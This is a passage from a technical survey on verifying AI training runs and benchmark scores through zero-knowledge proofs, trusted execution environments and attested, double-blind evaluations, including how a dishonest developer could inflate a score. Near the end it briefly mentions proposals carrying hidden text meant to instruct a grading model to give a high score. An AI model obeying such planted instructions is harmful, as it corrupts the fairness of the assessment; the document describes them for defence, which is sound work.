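The verifier could instead do the replays on its own machines, as in proof-of-learning, so that it would not have to trust a program the trainer controls. But it would need GPUs and access to the weights and data, and differences in hardware would again keep the results from matching exactly.

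### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check a computation without trusting the trainer's machine, repeating the work or seeing the weights and data. The trainer commits to the weights and data, runs the computation, and produces a short proof that the declared computation leads to the claimed result. But the verifier must know which computation the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) therefore warns that such proofs generally don't hide the training method, which is often a trade secret.

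The proofs use random checks that are far cheaper than the original calculation. Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple one in the 1970s. Suppose the trainer claims that A times B equals C, where the rows of each matrix are:

- A: (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B: (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C: (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The verifier picks a random vector, such as r = (1, 2), and multiplies B by r to get (17, 23). Multiplying A by this result gives (63, 143). C times r is also (63, 143), so the claim that C = AB passes. If the trainer had written 51 in place of 50, C times r would be (63, 145), and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the standard method of computing the product.

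Current systems mostly use a more elaborate random check called sumcheck, which works even when the verifier has only commitments to the matrices. Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as sums and products, so the trainer instead proves that every pair of input and output appears in a table agreed in advance.

#### What the proofs cost

The proof takes little computation to check but is slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons. AI hardware is built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits wide. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model.

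*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, generating the proof takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier.

The largest models for which training steps have been proved so far were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof took two to four minutes on one GPU, the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For the slowest of these models, 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take about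 three days to prove, or nine if the trainer had to redo all the commitments at each step. Those figures are for steps that use a single training example, and real steps usually use many.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report only 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step. The figure is hard to compare because, according to Xia and colleagues, the paper does not give the model size.

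Proving every step of a large model's original training is not yet feasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that doing so would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They also object that existing systems prove a fixed-point version of the calculation, which rounds differently from the floating-point arithmetic the GPU performed.

Their alternative is to prove randomly chosen parts of the real calculation. If 1% of a matrix's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. They estimate that the trainer's extra costs would be 2% to 10% of the training budget. They have not built the system, expect a working prototype to take about three years, and list thirteen open problems. The design also needs a network tap or a similar outside device, because a trainer who makes all the commitments could make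 consistent ones for a computation that never happened.

#### Proving the score and skipping the training

Some newer work avoids proving the training steps. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that earlier protocols prove the whole iterative process. Their title suggests basing the proof on how close the final model is to an optimum instead. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test material, then runs the model on that material and proves the result. The work required doesn't depend on how long the training took.

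Proving the main operations for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, the proofs for all 200 benchmark questions would take a little over seven hours.

When a model generates text, the proof must cover every token, and proving speeds vary widely. Xia and colleagues list one system that handles 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. They also list the company Attestable's figure of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single GPU. At Attestable's speed, 200 answers of 500 tokens each would take about half an hour.

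A proof of this kind is more useful than a proof of training for checking a published benchmark score. It exposes an invented number, a skipped question or a substituted model, if the verifier can match the released weights to the commitment. The auditor should write new questions, because the trainer may have trained on the public ones. A trainer who gets a bad result can still withhold the proof, but the auditor will know.

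## Hardware attestation of a training run

A zero-knowledge proof usually takes much longer to produce than the computation it covers. Hardware attestation typically adds about a second, because the processor signs a statement of which program it ran instead of proving that the arithmetic is right. The verifier accepts the result if they trust the program, the processor, and the company that made the processor.

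### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary machine, the administrator can read and change the memory of any running program. A trainer who administers their own machine could let the evaluation script compute 0.790, then overwrite the number before the script logs it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that prevents this by isolating a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

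Intel's SGX isolates a single application in a region of memory called an enclave. Enclaves used to be small; the SGX hardware that Paccagnella and colleagues used in 2020 had 128 MB of protected memory for all the enclaves on a machine. Newer processors can isolate a whole virtual machine running an ordinary operating system, so existing training code runs without a rewrite. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Some recent GPUs, starting with NVIDIA's H100 generation, have their own trusted execution environment (TEE).

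The isolation provided by a trusted execution environment (TEE) helps a remote verifier only if the verifier can tell that the trainer used it. The processor therefore hashes the software and settings loaded into the TEE and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that the trainer can't read. The verifier compares this measurement with a reference value, the measurement expected for approved software.

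### One attestation from start to finish

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that attests the training, evaluation and use of language models. They built it on an Intel processor with TDX and one H100 GPU. An evaluation goes through these steps:

1. The trainer's hypervisor loads a virtual machine image, which contains the operating system and the evaluation program. A trusted Intel component, the TDX module, hashes the image before it starts. The trainer can load a different image, but that changes the measurement.
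2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and supplies a signed token that lists them, including whether its confidential mode is on.
3. Somebody requests an evaluation and sends a challenge, a value such as a timestamp that ties the answer to this request.
4. The program copies the model and the test questions into protected memory and hashes them there. If it hashed the files on disk, the trainer could swap them between the hashing and the evaluation.
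5. The program runs the evaluation on the processor and the GPU, then hashes the score.
6. The program passes the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes to the TDX module. The processor adds the measurements of the image and of the TDX module itself, and computes a message authentication code over the whole report.
7. The hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs in SGX on the same machine. The quoting enclave checks the code, which would expose any change along the way, and signs the contents. The signed version is the quote.

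The signature is necessary because a remote verifier doesn't have the secret key behind the message authentication code.

The verifier first follows the signature through a chain of certificates to Intel, to confirm that a genuine processor produced the quote. It then checks the challenge, compares the measurements and the GPU's token with reference values, and looks at the hashes of the inputs and the result. Intel and NVIDIA can supply reference values for their own components, but the value for the image has to come from someone who has read and approved the evaluation program.

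*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same checks for a different use and notes that their strength depends on the particular TEE, an up-to-date list of reference values, and trust in the manufacturer's attestation service.

### The quote for the 84.0% score

Suppose the team evaluates the model that really scores 79.0%. The quote would contain the following:

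| Part of the quote | What it covers | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Image measurement | Operating system and evaluation program | Reference value for the approved program |
| TDX module measurement | Intel's trusted component | Intel's reference value |
| Operation | "Evaluation" | The team's claim |
| Challenge | A timestamp or random number | The expected value |
| Model hash | The weights | Hash of the released weights |
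| Tokenizer hash | The component that splits text into tokens | Hash of the released tokenizer |
| Test-set hash | The 200 questions | Hash of the official benchmark |
| Score hash | 0.790 | Hash of the published score |
| GPU token | The GPU's firmware and settings | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Signature | Everything above | Intel's certificates |

If the team publishes 84.0%, the hash of the published score won't match the one in the quote. But the team could still get a genuine quote containing the hash of 0.840 by loading an image whose program always returns 0.840, running the approved program on only 188 questions, or evaluating a larger model than the one it released. Intel's signature would be valid in all three cases, because it shows only that a real Intel processor ran some program. The image measurement exposes the fake program, the test-set hash exposes the missing questions,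 and the model hash exposes the larger model, but only to a verifier who has the right values to compare them with.

A verifier can't tell from one attestation quote how many others exist. A team that evaluates its model twenty times gets twenty valid quotes and can show only the best one. To limit this kind of selection when a model answers a prompt, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish random challenges that expire. The team could still make several attempts before a challenge expires, so the verifier would also have to issue each challenge to one team for one attempt and treat a missing answer as a failure.

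A quote for a training run has the same form, with the training data, model design, settings and tokenizer as inputs and the trained weights as output. If the hash of those weights also appears in an evaluation quote, the verifier knows that the score belongs to the model the attested run produced.

### Attesting the logger or the computation

A vendor could accurately describe a training log as "protected by hardware" even if every number in it were invented. What the protection covers depends on which program runs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

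Custos, a system by Paccagnella and colleagues, runs the logger inside an SGX enclave. It protects the operating system's log of the programs it runs and the files they open. This log can grow by hundreds of thousands of entries per second. The enclave adds each entry to a running hash and signs the hash only when an auditor asks for it, so the slow step, a 129-microsecond signature, happens once per block of entries.

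Custos takes 0.92 microseconds to add one entry. From this, Paccagnella and colleagues calculate that it could handle up to 1,086,956 entries per second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier SGX logger on the same hardware. Actual rates may be lower because the rest of the logging software may be slower. In tests with three server programs and a scientific one, Custos added between 1.3% and 6.4% to the running time, compared with ordinary logging. The added time would be negligible for a training script that logs a few metrics per second.

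Custos works well against an intruder. Paccagnella and colleagues replayed a recorded attack on one of 100 networked machines that audited each other. When the attacker gained full control and erased the log, the other machines already had copies of everything except the last two seconds. The next audit detected the erasure three seconds later.

Paccagnella and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of a machine decides what it logs from then on. A dishonest trainer has full control from the beginning, so Custos, like a forward-secure log, does little against one.

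Suppose the team runs its evaluation script outside the enclave, and the script sends the constant 0.840 to a logger inside. The logger signs the entry, and the processor issues a genuine quote with the approved logger's measurement. The verifier can be sure that the logger received 0.840, but not that a model achieved that score.

To attest the computation, the team has to put the evaluation program inside the TEE along with the model and the questions, as PAL\*M does. The measurement then covers the code that counts the correct answers.

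A company that hosts training records might still want to protect its logger this way so that customers could check that the company's staff had not altered their records. The hardware attestation that Keita and Homan plan for K-Veritas would have the same limit if it protected only the observer.

### Training inside a CPU enclave

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, runs ordinary Python and PyTorch code inside an SGX enclave. The enclave's measurement includes a hash of that code and the libraries it uses. A separate certificate lists the claims each approved enclave may issue, so an enclave built to report accuracy can't issue one about training data.

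Laminator produces four main kinds of attestation. The added time is relative to the same job in an enclave without attestation:

| Attestation | What it ties together | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | A dataset and a statistic about it, such as the ratio of men to women | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | Data, settings and model design with the trained weights | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy | Weights and test set with the score | At most 0.35% |
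| Single answer | A model and an input with the output | 40% to 3,955% |

The relative overhead in the last row is high because the jobs are so short. Producing an attestation takes roughly 20 to 30 milliseconds whatever it covers, while the smallest model needs less than one millisecond to load its input and answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once, when the enclave starts, and using that key to sign each answer in software. Their table lists the added time as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the running times in the same table give 17% to 117%, so the table apparently shows ratios labelled as percentages. Even at the higher figures, the method is a large improvement over attesting each answer separately.

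Laminator's main limitation is that it uses only the CPU. The largest network that Duddu and colleagues trained had 14.7 million weights. Training a text classifier with two million weights for five passes over 37,500 film reviews took 59 hours. The small percentages in the table also exclude any overhead from SGX itself.

Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees which computation ran, not that it was correct. If the approved evaluation program has a bug that counts blank answers as right, the inflated score will still come with a valid quote.

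### Data that arrives in random order

Language models need GPUs and much larger datasets, and the size of the datasets causes a problem for attestation. The Pile, a widely used collection of text, takes up more than 800 GB and doesn't fit in the protected memory of most machines. Training software therefore leaves such a dataset on disk, which the trainer controls, and reads records as needed. If the program hashed the whole dataset at the start, the trainer could replace records afterwards, and the model would train on data that the hash doesn't cover.

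The program can avoid this by hashing each record as it reads it. But training usually reads records in a random order, and the output of an ordinary hash chain depends on that order. Two honest runs on the same data would produce different hashes, and neither would match a reference value computed in advance.

Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

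MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here M is the collection of records, h(b) is the number for record b, and M_b is how often b occurs. The multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. As a small example, take the prime 101 and three records whose numbers are 5, 7 and 11:

5 × 7 × 11 = 385, which leaves 82.

Reading the records in the order 11, 5, 7 also gives a product of 385 and a remainder of 82. If the trainer replaces the record numbered 7 with one numbered 8, the product is 440 and the remainder is 36. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime so that nobody can find a different set of records with the same result.

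The trainer could also return unchanged records in the wrong positions, for instance by sending record 2 when the program asks for record 1. The order of the training data can affect a model's behaviour, and multiplying hashes of the records alone wouldn't reveal the swap. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the position the program requested, so record 2 has a different hash in position 1 than in position 2.

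The multiset hash works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For a program that uses part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. To connect the multiset hash with the ordinary file hash that a dataset's publisher is likely to provide, an attested program can read the dataset and compute both. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, so the full collection would take about nine hours if the time grows in proportion. The team would have to do it only once per dataset.

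### What PAL\*M costs

Hashing a record this way takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the program does with the record next. This adds little time to fine-tuning a model with four to eight billion weights, which takes at least 197 milliseconds per record. But preparing a record for training takes only about four milliseconds, so hashing increases that time by more than half.

Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead for common operations as under 11%. They divide the added time by the total running time, which produces a lower figure than dividing by the time the job would have taken without PAL\*M. Even by their measure, two common cases go slightly over, an evaluation at 11.24% and a chat session at 11.39%. The running times they report give these increases over the same job without PAL\*M:

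| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning three models (4 to 8 billion weights) | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 0.9% to 2.6% | 8% to 13% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Computing statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 74% |

The overhead of operations without a dataset varies just as much. A chat session of 50 prompts took 4% to 13% longer, but a single prompt took 84% to 198% longer, mostly because PAL\*M has to hash billions of weights before it can attest one answer. A benchmark of 200 questions adds little overhead (first column) because it easily fits in protected memory.

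All these figures use the same confidential virtual machine as the baseline for PAL\*M, so they exclude the overhead of TDX itself. A faster multiset hash, built on elliptic curves, cut the hashing time for one operation by 47%. But its running time depends on the data, so an observer could learn something about private records by timing it.

### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches through every possible exchange of messages for an attack. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor. They proved that the signing keys stay secret and that a verifier accepts a quote only if the inputs had been loaded into protected memory, the output came from applying the named operation to those inputs, and the quoting enclave checked the report before signing the quote. The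 proof covers datasets in memory and on disk, with public and confidential outputs.

A proof about a protocol omits much of the system. The model represents the evaluation as an abstract function, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the scoring script. It also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't cover what happens if someone reassigns the GPU. The proof shows that the measured image was installed, but the verifier must still check whether that image is the approved one.

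The claim about confidential outputs also needs care, because tools like Tamarin assume that an attacker can't reverse a hash. That is reasonable for a long document, but not for a benchmark score, which an attacker could guess. The team would have to hash the score together with a random number, as in a public log.

The launch measurement covers the image as it was loaded. *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, points out that this measurement can't reveal an attack on the running program, such as one that corrupts the model's weights in memory. The thesis proposes a monitor called EVOLVE, which watches which parts of the program write to the output and stops an attacker from diverting the program into the monitor's own code. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) develops the monitor further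 and bases its checks on formally verified components. The thesis reports a test of EVOLVE on a program that directs inputs to different classifiers, a much smaller job than training a language model.

### A trusted processor that checks an untrusted GPU

Many GPUs in use have no trusted execution environment (TEE). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives NVIDIA's V100, A100 and RTX 4090 as examples, and predicts that owners will replace them slowly because they are expensive. Servers whose main processors have a TEE are already common, so the paper's method trains on an ordinary GPU and uses a trusted virtual machine on the main processor to check a random sample of the GPU's work.

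The system certifies differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's data has much influence on the trained model. The training method limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a motive to advertise the guarantee but leave out the noise.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The GPU computes how each example would change the weights, limits the size of each change, and sends the average to the trusted machine.
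2. The trusted machine then decides at random whether to check the step. The GPU can't adapt its answer because it has already sent it.
3. The trusted machine adds the noise and updates its own copy of the weights. It sends the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.
4. If the step was selected, the trusted machine recomputes it in the background while training continues. It issues a certificate only after every check has passed.

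The design resembles Training Witnesses, but Liu and Sharma use a scrambled program to keep the trainer out, while Ge and colleagues use the processor.

On language tasks, checking 10% of the steps increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%, and checking 15% increased it by up to 30.2%. Training entirely inside the trusted machine would have taken an estimated 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, based on five steps.

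#### Room for cheating

The processor and the GPU round their results differently, so the trusted machine has to tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest trainer could use this tolerance to nudge every step towards a better model without being detected. Ge and colleagues restrict this by adding up the discrepancies on the checked steps and ending the run when the total exceeds a fixed limit. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the trusted machine repeats the calculation at higher precision before it decides.

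For larger deviations, the chance of escaping detection follows the formula for replayed steps. If the trusted machine checks 10% of the steps, a trainer who falsifies 50 of them escapes detection with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Ge and colleagues chose 50 because that many false steps improved results only a little in their tests, by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points.

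The safety margin is thinner for image models. With a weaker privacy setting, 120 false steps raised an image classifier's accuracy from 72.2% to 85.4%. Checking this model is so slow that Ge and colleagues timed it only at rates of 2% and 5%. At 2%, all 120 false steps would go undetected about 9% of the time.

Ge and colleagues assume that the trainer wants a more accurate model. They calculate that a trainer who used the false steps to expose one particular person's data could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. Their certificate is therefore better evidence that a company didn't cut corners than that it didn't deliberately leak data. The certificate doesn't cover benchmark scores, which would need an attested evaluation of the certified weights.

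### Many GPUs and many machines

PAL\*M and the system by Ge and colleagues each ran on one GPU. Large language models train on thousands of GPUs, which must combine their results after every step and, in confidential mode, protect this traffic. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) attributes the slowdown in confidential multi-GPU training to these exchanges, which are larger and more frequent than the transfers between processor and GPU that earlier studies had measured. It suggests changing how much data the GPUs send in each exchange.

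The hardware has improved since the H100. Ge and colleagues write that the H100 and H200 pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably, and that full support across processor and GPU arrived only with recent platforms such as the Blackwell B200. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. According to VentureBeat, it is the first to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the links between GPUs. On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed as without encryption. NVIDIA also says the system is in full production.

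A rack is harder to attest than to encrypt, because the verifier needs evidence that every processor, GPU and switch was genuine and correctly configured, and that together they formed the system that did the training. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA still listed such attestation among its challenges and presented a solution for confidential computing across several machines.

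The verifier also has to combine the evidence from all the machines into one statement about the run. The multiset hash helps with the data, because each machine can hash the records it read, and the product of those hashes is the hash of the whole dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the rest to future work, including how to deal with a compromised machine. Such a machine could send false updates to all the others, and their quotes would still be valid.

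A laboratory can own the right hardware without attesting its training. Companies mostly buy confidential computing to keep data and models secret, and they can use it without ever giving an outsider an attestation quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues write that AI companies are exploring confidential virtual machines, but one example they cite, a 2025 report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, is about running finished models for users. To attest a training run for outsiders, a laboratory would also have to publish the quotes and let somebody approve its training program, which it may consider a trade secret.

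## Evaluations run inside attested hardware

An evaluation is much easier to attest than a large training run because it often fits on one machine and ends within hours. The scoring program is also usually public or belongs to the evaluator, so both sides can agree on its hash before the evaluation runs.

Both sides also have reasons to use the hardware. The company wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret, because a model that has trained on them will score too high. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary systems has to protect both. Normally one side gives up its secrecy, usually the evaluator, who sends the questions in plain text through the company's online service. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no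 company that has handed over frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

People who run such evaluations call any trusted execution environment an enclave, even one that isolates a whole virtual machine.

### What an attested score has to bind

The signature on an attested score must cover five items. The table shows how the team with the 79.0% model could reach 84.0% if one were missing.

| Item | How the team could reach 84.0% without it |
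|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Evaluate a larger model than the one it names |
| Hash of the test set | Leave out twelve hard questions |
| Prompts and settings | Show the model worked examples before each question |
| Scoring code | Ignore answers that the program can't read |
| Result | Change the number after the program has computed it |

Prompts, settings and scoring rules can move a score by more than five points. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 500 questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model scored 51.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% when they were excluded. An uncompressed copy scored 58.9%, compared with a published figure of 66.7% for prompts with five worked examples. In the running example, if twelve of the 42 wrong answers were unreadable, excluding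 them would leave 158 right out of 188, or 84.0%.

A setting can also remove questions from an evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues' program skips any prompt longer than the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. A team could lower that limit to drop long questions, and the hash of the test set would still match.

The signature must also cover the result. The main text of Attestable Audits describes an attestation that covers the model, the test and the result, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. This is probably a mistake, since the pseudocode has others, such as decrypting the auditor's upload with the developer's key. But if a programmer followed it literally, the signature would be valid whatever score was published with it.

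### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues' design has three stages, each run in a fresh enclave. When an enclave starts, it creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. Each party can therefore check the enclave's software and then encrypt its files so that only that enclave can open them.

1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer uploads the model, and the enclave compresses it by storing each weight with fewer bits. It signs the hashes of both versions.
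2. Audit. The developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the enclave's own program. It releases one combined result and sends the attestation to a transparency log.
3. Use. Another enclave fetches the attestations from the log and shuts down if the developer loads a model with a different hash. Users get each answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

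Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. They used it to run the compressed Llama model on MMLU, on a summarising task, and on ToxicChat, a set of user messages that includes attempts to provoke harmful answers.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
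| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, a benchmark of 200 questions with 500-token answers (100,000 tokens in total) would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the cost of running on four cores without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU. On four cores, the enclave reduced the speed by only 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine.

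Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a GPU to bring the overhead down to about five times. A later measurement is far better than that. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode made ordinary use 6.7% slower. (Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave platform.)

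The overhead rose to 33.4% when Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, attached a tool that copies out the model's internal activity. The tool forces the CPU to send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and in confidential mode that traffic crosses an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could avoid some of this overhead.

### The double-blind pilot

Llama's weights and the three benchmarks are public, so Schnabl and colleagues' experiment involved no confidential model or data. Neither did a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

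In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced an evaluation in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "frontier class". That label is generous, because Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family that Google released in 2025, and it ran on a single GPU.

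| Party | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs it |
| Google Cloud | A virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with one H100, and the attestation service |
| MLCommons, a benchmark consortium | Prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety test, which no model had ever processed |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit | Encrypting the prompts, then decrypting and grading the answers |
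| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts, for a separate run on harmful content in Singapore's context |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | PySyft, the open-source software that manages uploads and approvals |

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the test code.
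2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real code and private files, and may black out parts of the code.
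6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the evaluation only after both approvals, and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

Blacked-out code is a problem because an evaluator can't normally approve a program without reading it. In the pilot, the hidden parts could call only functions from an agreed list. These are elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of them can send data over a network, so code built entirely from them can't pass the prompts to anyone. The list protects the score less well, since hidden arithmetic could make the model answer more cautiously than the public version does.

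#### What AVERI could and could not check

AVERI could compare the enclave's signed hash with the expected value and read PySyft's code. But Gemini relies on proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or have all of it checked against the list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

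The enclave's operating system is open source and has published reference values, but an outsider who rebuilds it won't get the same hash, because each build takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but in the pilot this depended partly on trusting Google. Google code that nobody outside the company had fully inspected handled the decrypted prompts, on Google's cloud, under an attestation that Google signed. Google would probably have had to plan a leak. The set-up protects better against accidental leaks, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in the training data, and preventing these was one of its main aims.

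#### The results

The partners published the method but no score for Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the pilot report that Carly Tryens wrote for AVERI. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run, and it gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts credits for their models, including from Google DeepMind.

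The attestation covers how Gemini produced its answers but not the grades, because AVERI's staff assigned those outside the enclave. If AVERI published a score, readers would have to trust its grading. They would also need to know which version of the test AVERI used. Trask and colleagues give version 1.0 for the prompts and version 1.4 for the rules on what counts as a violation, so one version number would not identify the test.

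Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they cite NVIDIA's 2023 tests and give no measurement from the pilot. They think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. Demand for such work may grow. MINT Research notes that from 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits.

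### The attested evaluation bundle

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a system for grant agencies that goes further than the pilot in recording individual answers. The agency uses a language model to help score research proposals and hides its scoring guide so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. A rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the declared guide to the unaltered proposal.

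For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle that contains:

- the hash of the file as the applicant submitted it
- the hash of the cleaned text, after software has stripped out hidden content that might instruct the model to give a high score
- the hash of everything the model read, including the instructions and the scoring guide
- the measurement of the model, guide, prompt template and software, with the processor's attestation
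- the model's output and its hash
- a timestamp from an outside authority

The agency publishes a manifest in a transparency log when it adopts its policy, listing the hashes of the approved model, guide, template and software. An appeals board can then check the processor's signature, compare the measurement with the manifest, match the output and the original file to their hashes, and confirm the date. The agency can't swap the model later and claim it had approved the new one all along. It could still approve a bad model from the start, so the paper favors having an independent body keep the manifest.

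The cleaning happens outside the enclave, which is a weak point. The board can't tell from the two hashes whether the software removed a hidden instruction or a good paragraph. To find out, it has to get the original file and repeat the cleaning. The paper also reports no prototype, so the running cost is unknown.

The same format would work for a benchmark. An auditor with a bundle for each of the 200 answers could recount the 158 correct ones, and a manifest published beforehand would set the questions and the scoring rule.

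### The public may use a different model

A company can get a genuine attested score for one model and serve another to the public. This needn't be deceptive, since companies regularly update models or compress them to save money. A model's name doesn't reliably identify the model being served. According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026. MLCommons requires anyone who quotes an AILuminate grade to name the system, the benchmark version and the date they looked up the grade. A reader then knows which system earned the grade, but not whether the company is still serving the same one.

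The third stage of Attestable Audits closes this gap, because the user's prompt reaches only an enclave that has checked the model's hash. This requires the company to serve its users from enclaves and the users' software to check the attestations. If anyone can download the model, the user can hash the file instead.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could use the optional compression stage to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. The attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In their tests the differences were small. Counting only readable answers, the model scored 56.2% on MMLU with 4-bit weights and 57.5% with 8-bit weights, and it gave 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500, respectively. This sample is too small to compare rare failures, which may matter most in a safety test. An auditor should preferably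 test the version that users get, including any filters and standing instructions that the company adds.

### The grader may be outside the enclave

A short program can score multiple-choice answers, but free text needs a person or another model to judge it. AILuminate's official test uses a group of safety models, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

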